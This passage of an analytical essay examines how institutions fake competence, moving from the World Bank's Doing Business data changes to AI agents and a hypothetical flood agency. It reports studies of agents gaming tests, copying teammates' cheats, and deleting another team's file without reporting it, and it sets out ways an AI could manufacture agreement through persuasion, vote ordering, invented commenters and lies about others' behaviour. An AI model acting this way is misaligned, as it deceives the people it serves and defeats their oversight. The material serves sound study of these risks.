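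The Bank also turned the data into a ranking and named the countries that had climbed the most. Governments used this recognition to attract foreign investors. When Narendra Modi became prime minister of India in 2014, he set 50th place as a target for his administration. In the years that followed, three things went wrong with the index: it measured law instead of practice, governments had a reason to reform whatever it counted, and the Bank's staff changed its data.

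Measuring the law was a problem even before anyone had a target. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010), in *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, compared the Doing Business index with surveys that asked firms about their experience. They compared three procedures in over 100 countries: getting an operating permit, getting a construction permit and importing goods.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, examine what happens when a government is unwilling or unable to enforce strict rules, and contrast rules with deals. Beck reports their finding that officials' application of the rules varies more between firms in one country than between countries. Suppose a country's law implies a wait of 180 days for a building permit. A firm that has made a deal may get its permit in a day, while a firm without one may wait a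 year. If parliament cut the legal time to 90 days, the country's score would improve, but both firms might wait as long as before. Beck adds that changes in a country's index scores often did not match changes in the obstacles its firms described.

Better measurement would not have removed the temptation to reform for the ranking. Beck warns that governments may rewrite laws to improve their rank and neglect the obstacles that matter most to firms. He also doubts that the index covered what matters to the many informal businesses in developing countries. A government that changes a law to gain ten places reports a real change, but an unreliable power supply or a corrupt customs office may have deserved its limited attention more.

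A ranking adds pressure because a country can improve and still fall in rank. This happened to China in the report for 2018, and the Bank's response led to a formal inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) drew on more than three dozen interviews and about five million documents, of which they reviewed 80,000.

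China had ranked 78th the year before, and its officials had complained repeatedly that this didn't reflect their reforms. The Bank was asking its member countries for more capital and needed China's goodwill. In the final draft China's score had gone up, but countries ranked near it had improved more, so it had dropped to 85th. Aides to the Bank's president asked staff to recalculate with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. The Bank's chief executive rejected this on political grounds. Staff then considered using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of their average, but this would have raised other countries as well. Finally, a small group looked for data points that were open to reasonable dispute and could be changed with the least damage to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes.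 China's score rose by nearly a point, and the published report ranked it 78th.

The inquiry blamed pressure from the president's office and from the chief executive and one of her advisers. It found no proof that the president had ordered improper changes. The chief executive denied asking the adviser to get involved, but the investigators found the staff's account more credible. Two years later, the same adviser, by then a director, had staff raise Saudi Arabia above Jordan on the list of most improved countries and withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on subjects the index covered, so the Bank was grading a client on work it had been paid to help with. Many employees told the investigators that this was a conflict of interest.

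The group searched China's data for the smallest change that would produce the required rank, withstand a challenge and affect nothing else. Staff under pressure did this by hand in a few days. An AI with permission to edit the records behind its own score could run the same search over every entry in the database.

The Bank paused the index in August 2020. The World Bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020) announced corrections for the four affected countries, the fourth of which was the United Arab Emirates. In September 2021, as the inquiry's findings became public, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the index and promised a new approach.

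That new approach became Business Ready, whose first edition appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It scores a country's regulations, the public services that help firms comply with them, and how efficiently the system works in practice, drawing partly on surveys of firms. It publishes separate scores and no overall ranking. The surveys address the problem of confusing law with practice, and without an overall ranking a prime minister can't make 50th place a target. A government can still pick the score that is easiest to raise, and the countries that the Bank grades still own it. Beck considers the ownership problem deeper than the conflict of interest over paid advice, because separating the advisers from the data team would not remove it.

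### When form and indicators do help

Doing Business did measure some real differences between countries. Beck, who wants the Bank to keep collecting such data without ranking countries, lists research that used it. Countries with heavier regulation of new firms had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, and no better public goods. Countries with credit bureaus and stronger rights for creditors had more developed financial sectors. Studies of individual reforms, such as those to business registration in Mexico and bankruptcy law in Colombia, were often consistent with these patterns.

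Comparisons between countries are weaker support for chasing the index than they seem, because countries adopted their laws for all sorts of reasons. If a country made registration easy because it had a competent civil service, it would show the correlation, but another country that copies the law to gain ten places may not have such a civil service. Studies that follow one reform in one country are more relevant to a reformer, but they too concern particular laws, and a government that climbs the ranking may have changed different ones.

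Copying an institution's form before it can do the work may still be useful. If every rich country relies on a professional civil service, poor countries might do well to set one up early and develop its ability over time. A new audit office with no experienced auditors can at least start training some, and citizens can later invoke in court a law that officials now ignore. Pritchett and colleagues consider a version of this argument and reply that quite different structures produce similar results. Dutch pupils do at least as well as the average for rich countries, in a system that mostly funds schools chosen by families instead of running them from one central ministry. Pritchett and colleagues accept copying where a problem has a technical solution that works everywhere, such as a cheap vaccine, but not where thousands of officials must use judgement face to face with the public.

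Their reply shows that no single form is necessary, but not that an early form is useless. Mozambique's C for practice could reflect a slow success that is only halfway complete. One grade can't settle this, but a series of grades could. If the form has been in place for ten years and practice has not improved, as with the absent teachers in India, ability isn't catching up with the form.

### When documents cost almost nothing

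Before language models, somebody had to write each district's plan, so having one on file was weak evidence of competence. A district whose officials knew their gates could write one in a week or two, while a disorganized district might never finish. Suppose that six of the ten districts can shut their gates in time, and that nine in ten capable districts file a plan by the deadline but only three in ten incapable ones do. A director who sees a plan can then raise the estimated chance that the district is capable from 60 percent to 82 percent. A missing plan is even more informative, since it lowers the estimate to 18 percent.

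Once an AI drafts the plans, all ten districts file on time, and the estimate for each is 60 percent. The directors also can no longer use missing plans to see where to send help. The same applies to audits, risk registers, training records and annual reports, which gave some indication of who could make the effort to produce them. In the earlier example of crews and paperwork, cheap documents pulled money away from training, but this loss of information occurs even if the AI costs nothing and the crews train as much as before.

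Mimicry also becomes easier when documents take little effort to produce. A language model has been trained on the published manuals of well-run agencies all over the world and can produce a close copy for any river. The copy may cite the right standards and contain no obvious mistakes, so reviewers can no longer rely on clumsy writing to spot a plan the agency couldn't carry out. If the same model then drafts the audit of the plan and the annual report on the audit, the three documents will agree, and reviewers can easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

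Premature load bearing could get worse for a related reason. The time it took to write procedures once helped limit their number. An AI can write forty sensible new procedures in a morning for a district with three employees, who still have to carry them out.

AI could equally help with what went wrong in Mozambique, where nobody asked officials what they needed. It could interview every gatekeeper, find out which pump fails in cold weather and write a two-page plan that the crew would use. But it would have little reason to do so if it were scored only on whether a plan exists.

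A small experiment on bank decisions shows how text can meet a requirement without being useful to the reader. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a written policy and 300 invented banking cases. The model could approve a case, decline it, escalate it or defer it for more information. A useful deferral names what is missing and explains why that prevents a decision. In 27 percent of the model's deferrals, at least one of those elements was too weak to help a reviewer. This figure is imprecise, since the reported uncertainty is what one would expect from only about ten deferrals.

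The experimenters then had fixed rules decide the clear-cut cases instead of the model, using standard wording that stated the exact threshold involved. The share of empty deferrals dropped to 7 percent. But the scoring automatically gave the standard wording full marks, and about 41 percent of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty. When the experimenters removed information from the case files, the deferrals as a whole scored higher for content than before, even though the share of correct decisions fell from 91 to 39 percent.

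### Agents that pass the check instead of doing the task

In the cases so far, the AI has only produced what someone asked for. It might also break the rules of a task in order to pass. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In tests, some current agents do this much more often than others.

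Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, the tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software components. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

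OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 percent of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The highest rates were 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5), so small differences between models with similar rates mean little. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be noise.

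Cheating is hard to count because human inspectors and AI judges both miss cases. Efroni's benchmark avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in its tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to review what each agent did in the institute's tests, and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

A low rate of cheating is good news for the flood agency, but it solves only part of the directors' problem. Cheating in these tests means doing something the task rules out. A perfectly obedient agent might still file ten well-written plans that no crew has read, because the directors asked for plans and filing them breaks no rule.

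Large projects also tend to use many agents, which read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer in order to pass.

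Teams shared a record of the code that each member had submitted in the previous round, usually with a label that said whether the automatic check had accepted or rejected it. The following results are all for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, and come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
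| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Team members also cheated without any example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of them did so. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they saw that sentence. Agents in a team with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. All of them could see the rule against cheating, and a plain description of how the check worked was enough to make many of them break it. A competence score also describes how the check works, and an AI that is supposed to raise the score has to know that description.

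Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, which fits the large difference it made when the code was identical. The record also shows agents a method that works, which fits the finding that most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled rejected. The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. A flood agency that rejects a hollow plan but leaves it in the shared folder may likewise find that others copy it.

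Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the team's record had no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating to about 20 percent. After the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the same warning.

The largest experiment linked 256 agents in a network where each could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted a single cheat and left out the labels. The share of cheats reached 30 percent after three further rounds where the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12 percent where they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated in 44 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in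 the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

These are programming problems with a deliberately broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages don't carry over to agents that write emergency plans. They also don't hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. For the flood agency, the equivalent would be telling the directors that the number of plans on file no longer shows which districts can shut their gates.

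## How could an AI create the appearance of agreement?

A third of the flood agency's readiness score comes from a yearly survey of whether the ten district heads agree with the agency's plan. The directors had good reason to include the survey, because there is no time during a flood to argue about who shuts which gate. The heads must settle that beforehand, and each must trust the others enough to act without checking on them. Deciding together is part of competence, and the easiest sign of it to count is stated agreement.

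When ten heads say they agree, the survey gives the same result whether they argued the plan through and accepted it or gave up objecting. Manufactured consensus is measured agreement that someone produces by steering people's beliefs, options or signals, without those people having come to agree.

A lack of visible problems is just as ambiguous in whole countries. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared public records of AI failures across countries from 2016 to 2024. Countries with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer recorded failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that these administrations may settle more problems internally and also make the rest harder for the public to see. The records can't show how much each effect contributes.

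### Persuading people

The most direct way to raise the survey score is to persuade the heads. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured their agreement with a given position on a 100-point scale. Models told just to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

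The same experiments included a small version of the agency's problem. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9. The selection did not reward accuracy, and across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

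AI can now change people's opinions better than skilled human persuaders can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and moved opinion by 8.3 points. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

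The advantage seems to come from volume. When the experimenters limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

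A median of ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a single conversation with every citizen would probably not produce a lasting consensus. But the agency's survey takes place once a year. An AI that spoke to every district head the evening before the survey would get credit for nearly the full effect, and the heads could return to their old views long before the next flood.

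Agreement in a survey may also poorly predict what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. However, the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. They rest on only 15 and 8 versions, so a moderate link could have gone unnoticed. Still, an AI that learns which arguments raise the survey score may not learn which ones lead people to act.

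All three studies paid British volunteers to talk with a stranger about an issue, and none tested whether a population came to agree. In national politics, rival campaigns with equally good AI might push opinion in opposite directions and cancel each other out, but the flood agency's AI has no rival in the valley.

### Choosing which options and documents people see

An AI can also create the appearance of agreement by choosing which questions to ask, without changing anyone's opinions. Suppose the ten heads must choose between three evacuation plans, A, B and C. Four prefer A to B and B to C, three prefer B to C and C to A, and three prefer C to A and A to B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by seven to three, B beats C by seven to three, and C beats A by six to four. Each plan loses to one of the others.

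The AI schedules two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining plan in the second. If the first vote is between A and B, C wins the second. If it is between B and C, A wins, and if it is between A and C, B wins. By choosing which pair goes first, the AI can get whichever plan it likes approved with 60 or 70 percent support in the final vote, even though everyone votes honestly and nobody changes their mind.

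Deciding which documents people read gives similar power. Niu describes how the emperors of China's Tang dynasty, after a major rebellion, had palace eunuchs carry urgent military orders because the civil service was too slow. The eunuchs came to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and so which problems he treated as urgent. They did not always need to falsify the reports. An AI that condenses a long engineering report into two pages for ten busy heads can likewise leave out the paragraph about the bridge that floods first.

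An AI facilitator may shift a group's decisions unintentionally. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 people into groups of three to divide real donations among charities, with five minutes of text chat for each decision. In one of their two studies, each group held three discussions in random order, two with an AI facilitator and one without. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share of money that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mostly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although their shares of the conversation were no more equal than without one. The shift in donations comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the directors can learn little about whether an AI steered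 a process from how satisfied people were with it.

### Making dissent costly

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people hide what they want because saying it could hurt them. Niu illustrates it with a story from the end of China's Qin dynasty, recorded by the historian Sima Qian. The chancellor Zhao Gao was planning to revolt and wanted to know whether the court would obey him. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some stayed silent, some said it was a horse to please Zhao Gao, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who said "deer" prosecuted, and after that all the officials feared him.

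Everyone at court knew what the animal was. In Niu's reading of the story, the officials learned from the test how dangerous it was to tell the truth, and Zhao Gao learned who would tell it anyway. A survey of the court afterward would have found strong agreement with him.

The consequences of disagreeing can be much milder than prosecution. In a modern office, Niu suggests, they may be a damaged reputation or the label of obstructionist. The flood agency's AI might send every head who ticks "disagree" a request for a written explanation, followed by an hour-long meeting. It could intend this as careful listening, but a busy head would still learn that disagreeing takes an afternoon instead of one click. If the AI keeps whatever follow-up procedure leads to the highest agreement the next year, it may end up with a burdensome one without planning to silence anybody.

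Agreement of this kind can also collapse suddenly. Suppose that seven of the ten heads dislike the plan, but none wants to be the first to say so. Two of them would speak up if one other person had, a third if two had, and so on up to the seventh, who would wait for six. Nobody starts, so the survey shows 100 percent agreement. Then one of the first two, after a bad night with a leaking gate, stops caring about the consequences and objects. The other follows, then the third, and soon all seven have objected. Agreement drops to 30 percent, although six of the seven feel the same as before. If this happens during a flood, the agency loses its plan while it needs to use it.

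### Filling consultations with synthetic voices

If the agency also consults the public, an AI can invent participants. Suppose 200 residents comment on the plan, 120 against it and 80 in favour. If an AI posts 300 favourable comments under invented names, apparent support rises from 40 percent to 76 percent. The AI can't add a district head to the survey, but the heads read the comments, and one who believes that three-quarters of residents want the plan may drop a sound objection.

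*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of coordinated groups of AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. It separates documented trends from projections, and mentions growing public scepticism towards unverified content as one force against the danger. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) adds that neither a large volume of AI-written political posts nor a set of fake personas that people direct by hand is enough to make a swarm. The components of a swarm, such as memory, consistent personas and the ability to adapt a plan, are already emerging, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

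An experiment with mixed groups shows how artificial members can change a consensus even when none of them tries to deceive anyone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, set up groups of 24 that played 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, the players met in random pairs and described the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of everyone's final descriptions, and varied how many of the players were AI agents:

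| Agents among the 24 players | Consensus at the end, compared with an all-human group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8% higher |
| 8 | 23% lower |
| 12 | 15% lower |
| 18 | about 4% higher |

With three agents, the agents adapted to the people, and the final descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit". With 18, the people adapted to the agents, and the descriptions used words such as "triangle" and "square". Measured consensus was high in both groups, but people in the group with 18 agents reported less agreement with the final description.

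Part of that high score comes from arithmetic. A group of 24 contains 276 pairs. With 18 agents in the group, 153 of those pairs consist of two agents and only 15 consist of two people. The agents tended to describe the shape alike from the first round, so the score mostly measured how well they agreed with each other. A public consultation would have the same fault if its organizers couldn't tell residents from software. The agent-heavy group had only six people, and people don't have strong feelings about an abstract shape, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far real political opinions would move.

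### Giving people false beliefs about each other

People often base their decisions on what they expect others to do, which gives an AI another way to steer them. Heitzig and Potham propose an AI that tries to increase people's power to attain their goals. They predict that it might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when correct beliefs would make goals harder to attain. This could happen in coordination games and dilemmas in which the best joint outcomes are far from the ones people reach when each responds sensibly to the others. They offer this hypothesis without formal analysis.

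In the flood gate example, all ten gates must shut to keep the valley dry, and a crew ordered to shut its gate succeeds 95 percent of the time. A head who shuts a gate loses irrigation water, so each head gives the order only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that the other nine gates will all shut. Even if the other nine crews all get the order, that chance is only 63 percent. Heads who know this leave their gates open, and the valley floods. If the AI tells each head that the other crews succeed 99 percent of the time, the chance appears to be 91 percent, and all ten heads give the order. The crews' real success rate is still 95 percent, so the valley has a 60 percent chance of staying dry.

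The objective rewards this lie because it measures a person's capability by their actual chance of reaching a goal, given how everyone behaves. Beliefs affect the result only through the behaviour they cause. Heitzig and Potham suggest a model of human decisions in which people can be wrong about each other. The lie raises the chance of a dry valley, and no term in the formula penalizes it. The AI also averages over other goals that the neighbours might have, so the measured gain would be smaller, but it would still be positive.

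The formula leaves out the lie's effect on the heads' other decisions. A head may know the local crew's true record but believe the lie about the other nine. That head puts the risk of flooding at 13 percent, when it is really 40, and so may see no need to evacuate the lowest streets.

Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for any gap between how people expect each other to act and how the AI predicts they will act. This would discourage lying and give the AI a reason to share its predictions. They are not sure that such manipulation is always undesirable, since their AI would use it only when doing so increases people's power as measured by the formula.

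An even simpler lie for an AI scored on agreement is to tell each head that the other nine have already accepted the plan. If no head wants to be the only one holding out, all ten will accept, and the survey will show the agreement that the AI had falsely reported.

### Where AI helps people find common ground

Some disagreements last only because nobody has found wording that everyone could accept, and AI can help with those. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it in Britain with 5,734 people, mostly in groups of five. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined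 the predicted rankings as in an election and showed the group the top statements. The members chose one and criticised it, then the system revised it and the group voted again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous on the underlying issue rose from 22.8 percent to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions became no more united.

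The system searched for statements that people would endorse, so high endorsement alone would be weak evidence of real agreement. Other results are more convincing. People preferred revisions that took their criticisms into account to revisions that ignored them. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of about 36 percent in the revised statements. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. A system that merely smoothed over disagreement would probably have changed those views too. The experiments measured what people said straight after the discussion, so they don't show how long the agreement lasts or whether people would act on it.

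When the method is scaled up, endorsement can again become a poor proxy for agreement. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that a system that seeks endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. All ten heads would support "The agency should protect residents," but that statement would settle nothing about the gates. It is also hard to check whether a statement faithfully reflects a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose finding common ground in small groups first, then among groups of groups, so that participants can inspect each step.

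*Habermolt* (2026) identifies another limit, that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but a person whose representative has agreed to something may not have heard the arguments. Volpe, a critic cited in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), also objects to consensus as an aim, arguing that optimizing for it may conflict with deliberation and that Habermas himself did not want to steer discussion towards it.

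Steering opinion is also a normal part of leadership. A mayor arguing for a flood wall picks favourable facts, chooses when to hold the vote and tells each councillor that the others are starting to agree. If all such influence made agreement false, hardly any political decision would rest on real agreement. Whether agreement is real depends on how far people could have reached a different answer, which the directors can test.

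### Four tests for the evacuation plan

Agreement is real to the extent that people know the alternatives, could dissent without penalty, still agree after hearing the best objections, and can reverse the decision later. Suppose the agency plans to evacuate the whole valley over one bridge to shelters in the upper districts, and all ten heads said in the survey that they agree.

The directors could start by asking each head, without the AI's help, to describe the main alternative and give one reason for preferring it. The alternative is for each district to climb its nearest hill, which is slower but doesn't depend on the bridge. A head who has never heard of the hill plan hasn't chosen the bridge over it. The heads should also hear from each other directly, so that nobody agrees because they were falsely told that most of the others had.

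A secret ballot would help show whether district heads are afraid to disagree openly, if someone outside the agency counts it and the AI never sees the individual votes. If ten heads agree under their own names and only six in secret, four were hiding their views. The agency could then look for the reason, such as a rule that gives new pumps to loyal districts first.

The heads who voted against the plan should choose who presents the objections. They might pick the engineer who thinks the bridge will be under water before the gates are shut. If the AI replies, it should match the engineer's length and pace, since those limits removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. Much of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades with time, so the heads should vote again some weeks later, when perhaps five will still support the plan.

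To reverse the decision, the heads need a usable alternative as well as the right to vote again. If the agency has let the hill paths grow over and closed the old shelters, the heads can reject the bridge plan but have nothing to put in its place. A fixed date for reviewing the plan and a small budget for keeping the paths clear would make the choice reversible in practice.

The survey would show 100 percent agreement, and these tests would show about half that. The lower number is more useful to the directors because it comes with a specific worry about a bridge, which they can send someone to inspect. Even if all ten heads passed every test, they could be wrong about the bridge, since real agreement shows only that they decided together. The tests also take time the heads could spend on their gates, and an AI that knew the questions could coach every head to recite the case for the hills.

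## If the AI does the governing, whose competence has grown?

An AI could raise the flood agency's score by doing the agency's work itself, without any empty plans or false agreement. This is substitution, in which the AI improves an institution's performance while the people in it gain no ability or lose some.

An AI could begin to take over governing at a flood-control dispatch desk, where a duty officer reads the river forecast, decides which gates to shut and sends out the crews. In the first year, the AI only drafts the orders the officer has decided on. In the second year, it reads the forecast, ranks the options and recommends the best one, which the officer can accept by pressing a button. The officer accepts 98 out of 100 recommendations and turns out to be wrong to reject the other two. By the third year, the directors can see that waiting for the officer adds fifteen minutes to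 each response and almost never changes the outcome, so they let the AI send the orders itself.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as of work. It calls for stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting it. The agency moves from reversible to irreversible actions in the third year. By then the officer also finds it harder to object. A large gap in experience can keep the junior person in a cockpit from speaking up, and an officer faces a similar gap with a system that has been right hundreds of times.

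Here is how the agency's response times might develop, in invented figures:

| Year | Who decides | Response with the AI | Response with the AI switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officer | – | 60 minutes |
| 1 | Officer, using the AI's draft | 50 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 | Officer, using the AI's recommendation | 35 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 3 | AI | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 6 | AI | 18 minutes | 180 minutes |

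The readiness score uses only times recorded with the AI running, and those times are accurate. By the sixth year, the experienced officers have retired and their successors have never dispatched a crew by hand. The agency now depends on a system that could fail in a flood, since the storm that causes the flood may also cut the power and data lines.

The last column comes from a withdrawal test, which measures what an institution can do when the AI's help is removed. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a formal version. If $Q_H$ is how well people perform in periodic "AI-off" assessments, their drift between two dates is

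$$\frac{Q_H(t_2)-Q_H(t_1)}{t_2-t_1}.$$

A negative drift means people are losing ability. At the agency, unaided responses slow by an average of 20 minutes a year. Di Santi and Florida suggest improving the joint performance of people and AI only in ways that keep the drift at zero or above.

They also ask whether the pair does better than the stronger partner would alone. In their simulation, it did better only after they added a term that let human ability contribute to the result. Without that term it never did, even when they assumed that people lost no skill. This follows from how they built the model, so it isn't evidence about real teams, but it does identify a separate problem, which is that even a perfectly trained officer adds nothing to the response if they only watch the AI send orders.

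### How much skill do people lose?

Experiments with short tasks support the assumption that people do worse alone after relying on AI. One experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) compared 85 people who worked on reading-comprehension problems with an AI helper to 83 who worked without one. All had solved a test problem beforehand. On the last three problems, when nobody had help, the people who had used AI solved 76 percent and the others 89 percent. The AI users also skipped more problems, so they may have lost some willingness to try as well as some ability. Earlier experiments in the series showed the same pattern with mathematics problems.

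*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked a simulated AI assistant for help more often when asking cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. This is weaker evidence of lost skill, because people who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. They did not work significantly faster.

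How people use AI therefore seems to matter. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that prompted people to reflect on their own thinking made them less likely to leave the answer to the AI. However, keeping people from losing skill is easier than helping them do better afterwards than people who never had AI, which remains a challenge.

Evidence from experienced professionals is thinner. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known case, a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found a certain type of growth in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 percent. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures showed no significant decline. An earlier randomized trial had also found that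 this kind of AI did not improve detection, which makes it harder to attribute the drop to dependence on the AI.

An institution can also lose ability without anyone forgetting anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that when people expect AI to take over a task, employers and workers have less reason to invest in learning it. The flood agency's veterans might keep their skills until they retire, but the agency would still lose those skills if it trained nobody to replace them.

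### Keeping the title and losing control

Throughout, the duty officer keeps the job title and the legal power to overrule the AI. Niu calls this the Chancellor Trap, in which someone keeps the formal right to decide while the practical ability to govern moves to whoever selects the information, writes the drafts and defines good performance.

Niu's example of the power of drafts comes from China's Ming dynasty. In 1380, the Hongwu Emperor abolished the office of prime minister so that he alone would hold executive power. No single person could read all the reports from the provinces, so the court set up a body of secretaries who attached a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve a reply or write a different one. According to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Approving a reply was much easier than rejecting it, which meant working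 through the problem again from the beginning.

A polished AI draft creates the same imbalance, and Niu adds that blame makes it worse. An official who overrules the AI and is wrong can be blamed for ignoring an advanced tool, while one who follows it and is wrong can point to its good record. So even an official who never tires of checking drafts has a reason to accept them.

Niu looked for signs of this trap by comparing public records of AI failures in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu recorded whether a public database listed any AI incidents. The main predictor was the previous year's score on a United Nations index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1. The analysis compares each country with itself over time, so fixed differences between countries, such as their legal systems, can't explain the result.

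A rise of 0.1 in the index was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The underlying estimate (−1.004, standard error 0.498) narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level. In a second model, the same rise was associated with roughly half the odds of a recorded incident, and the estimate (−6.337, standard error 3.190) was just significant at that level. The number of incidents per million people showed no clear relationship with the index.

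This is weak evidence. The first model rests on 80 observations from ten countries. The second can use only countries that had incidents in some years and none in others, which leaves 48 observations from six countries. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so the yearly data contain fewer separate readings than they seem to. The database also covers incidents at private companies, and it is unclear how a government's online services would hide those.

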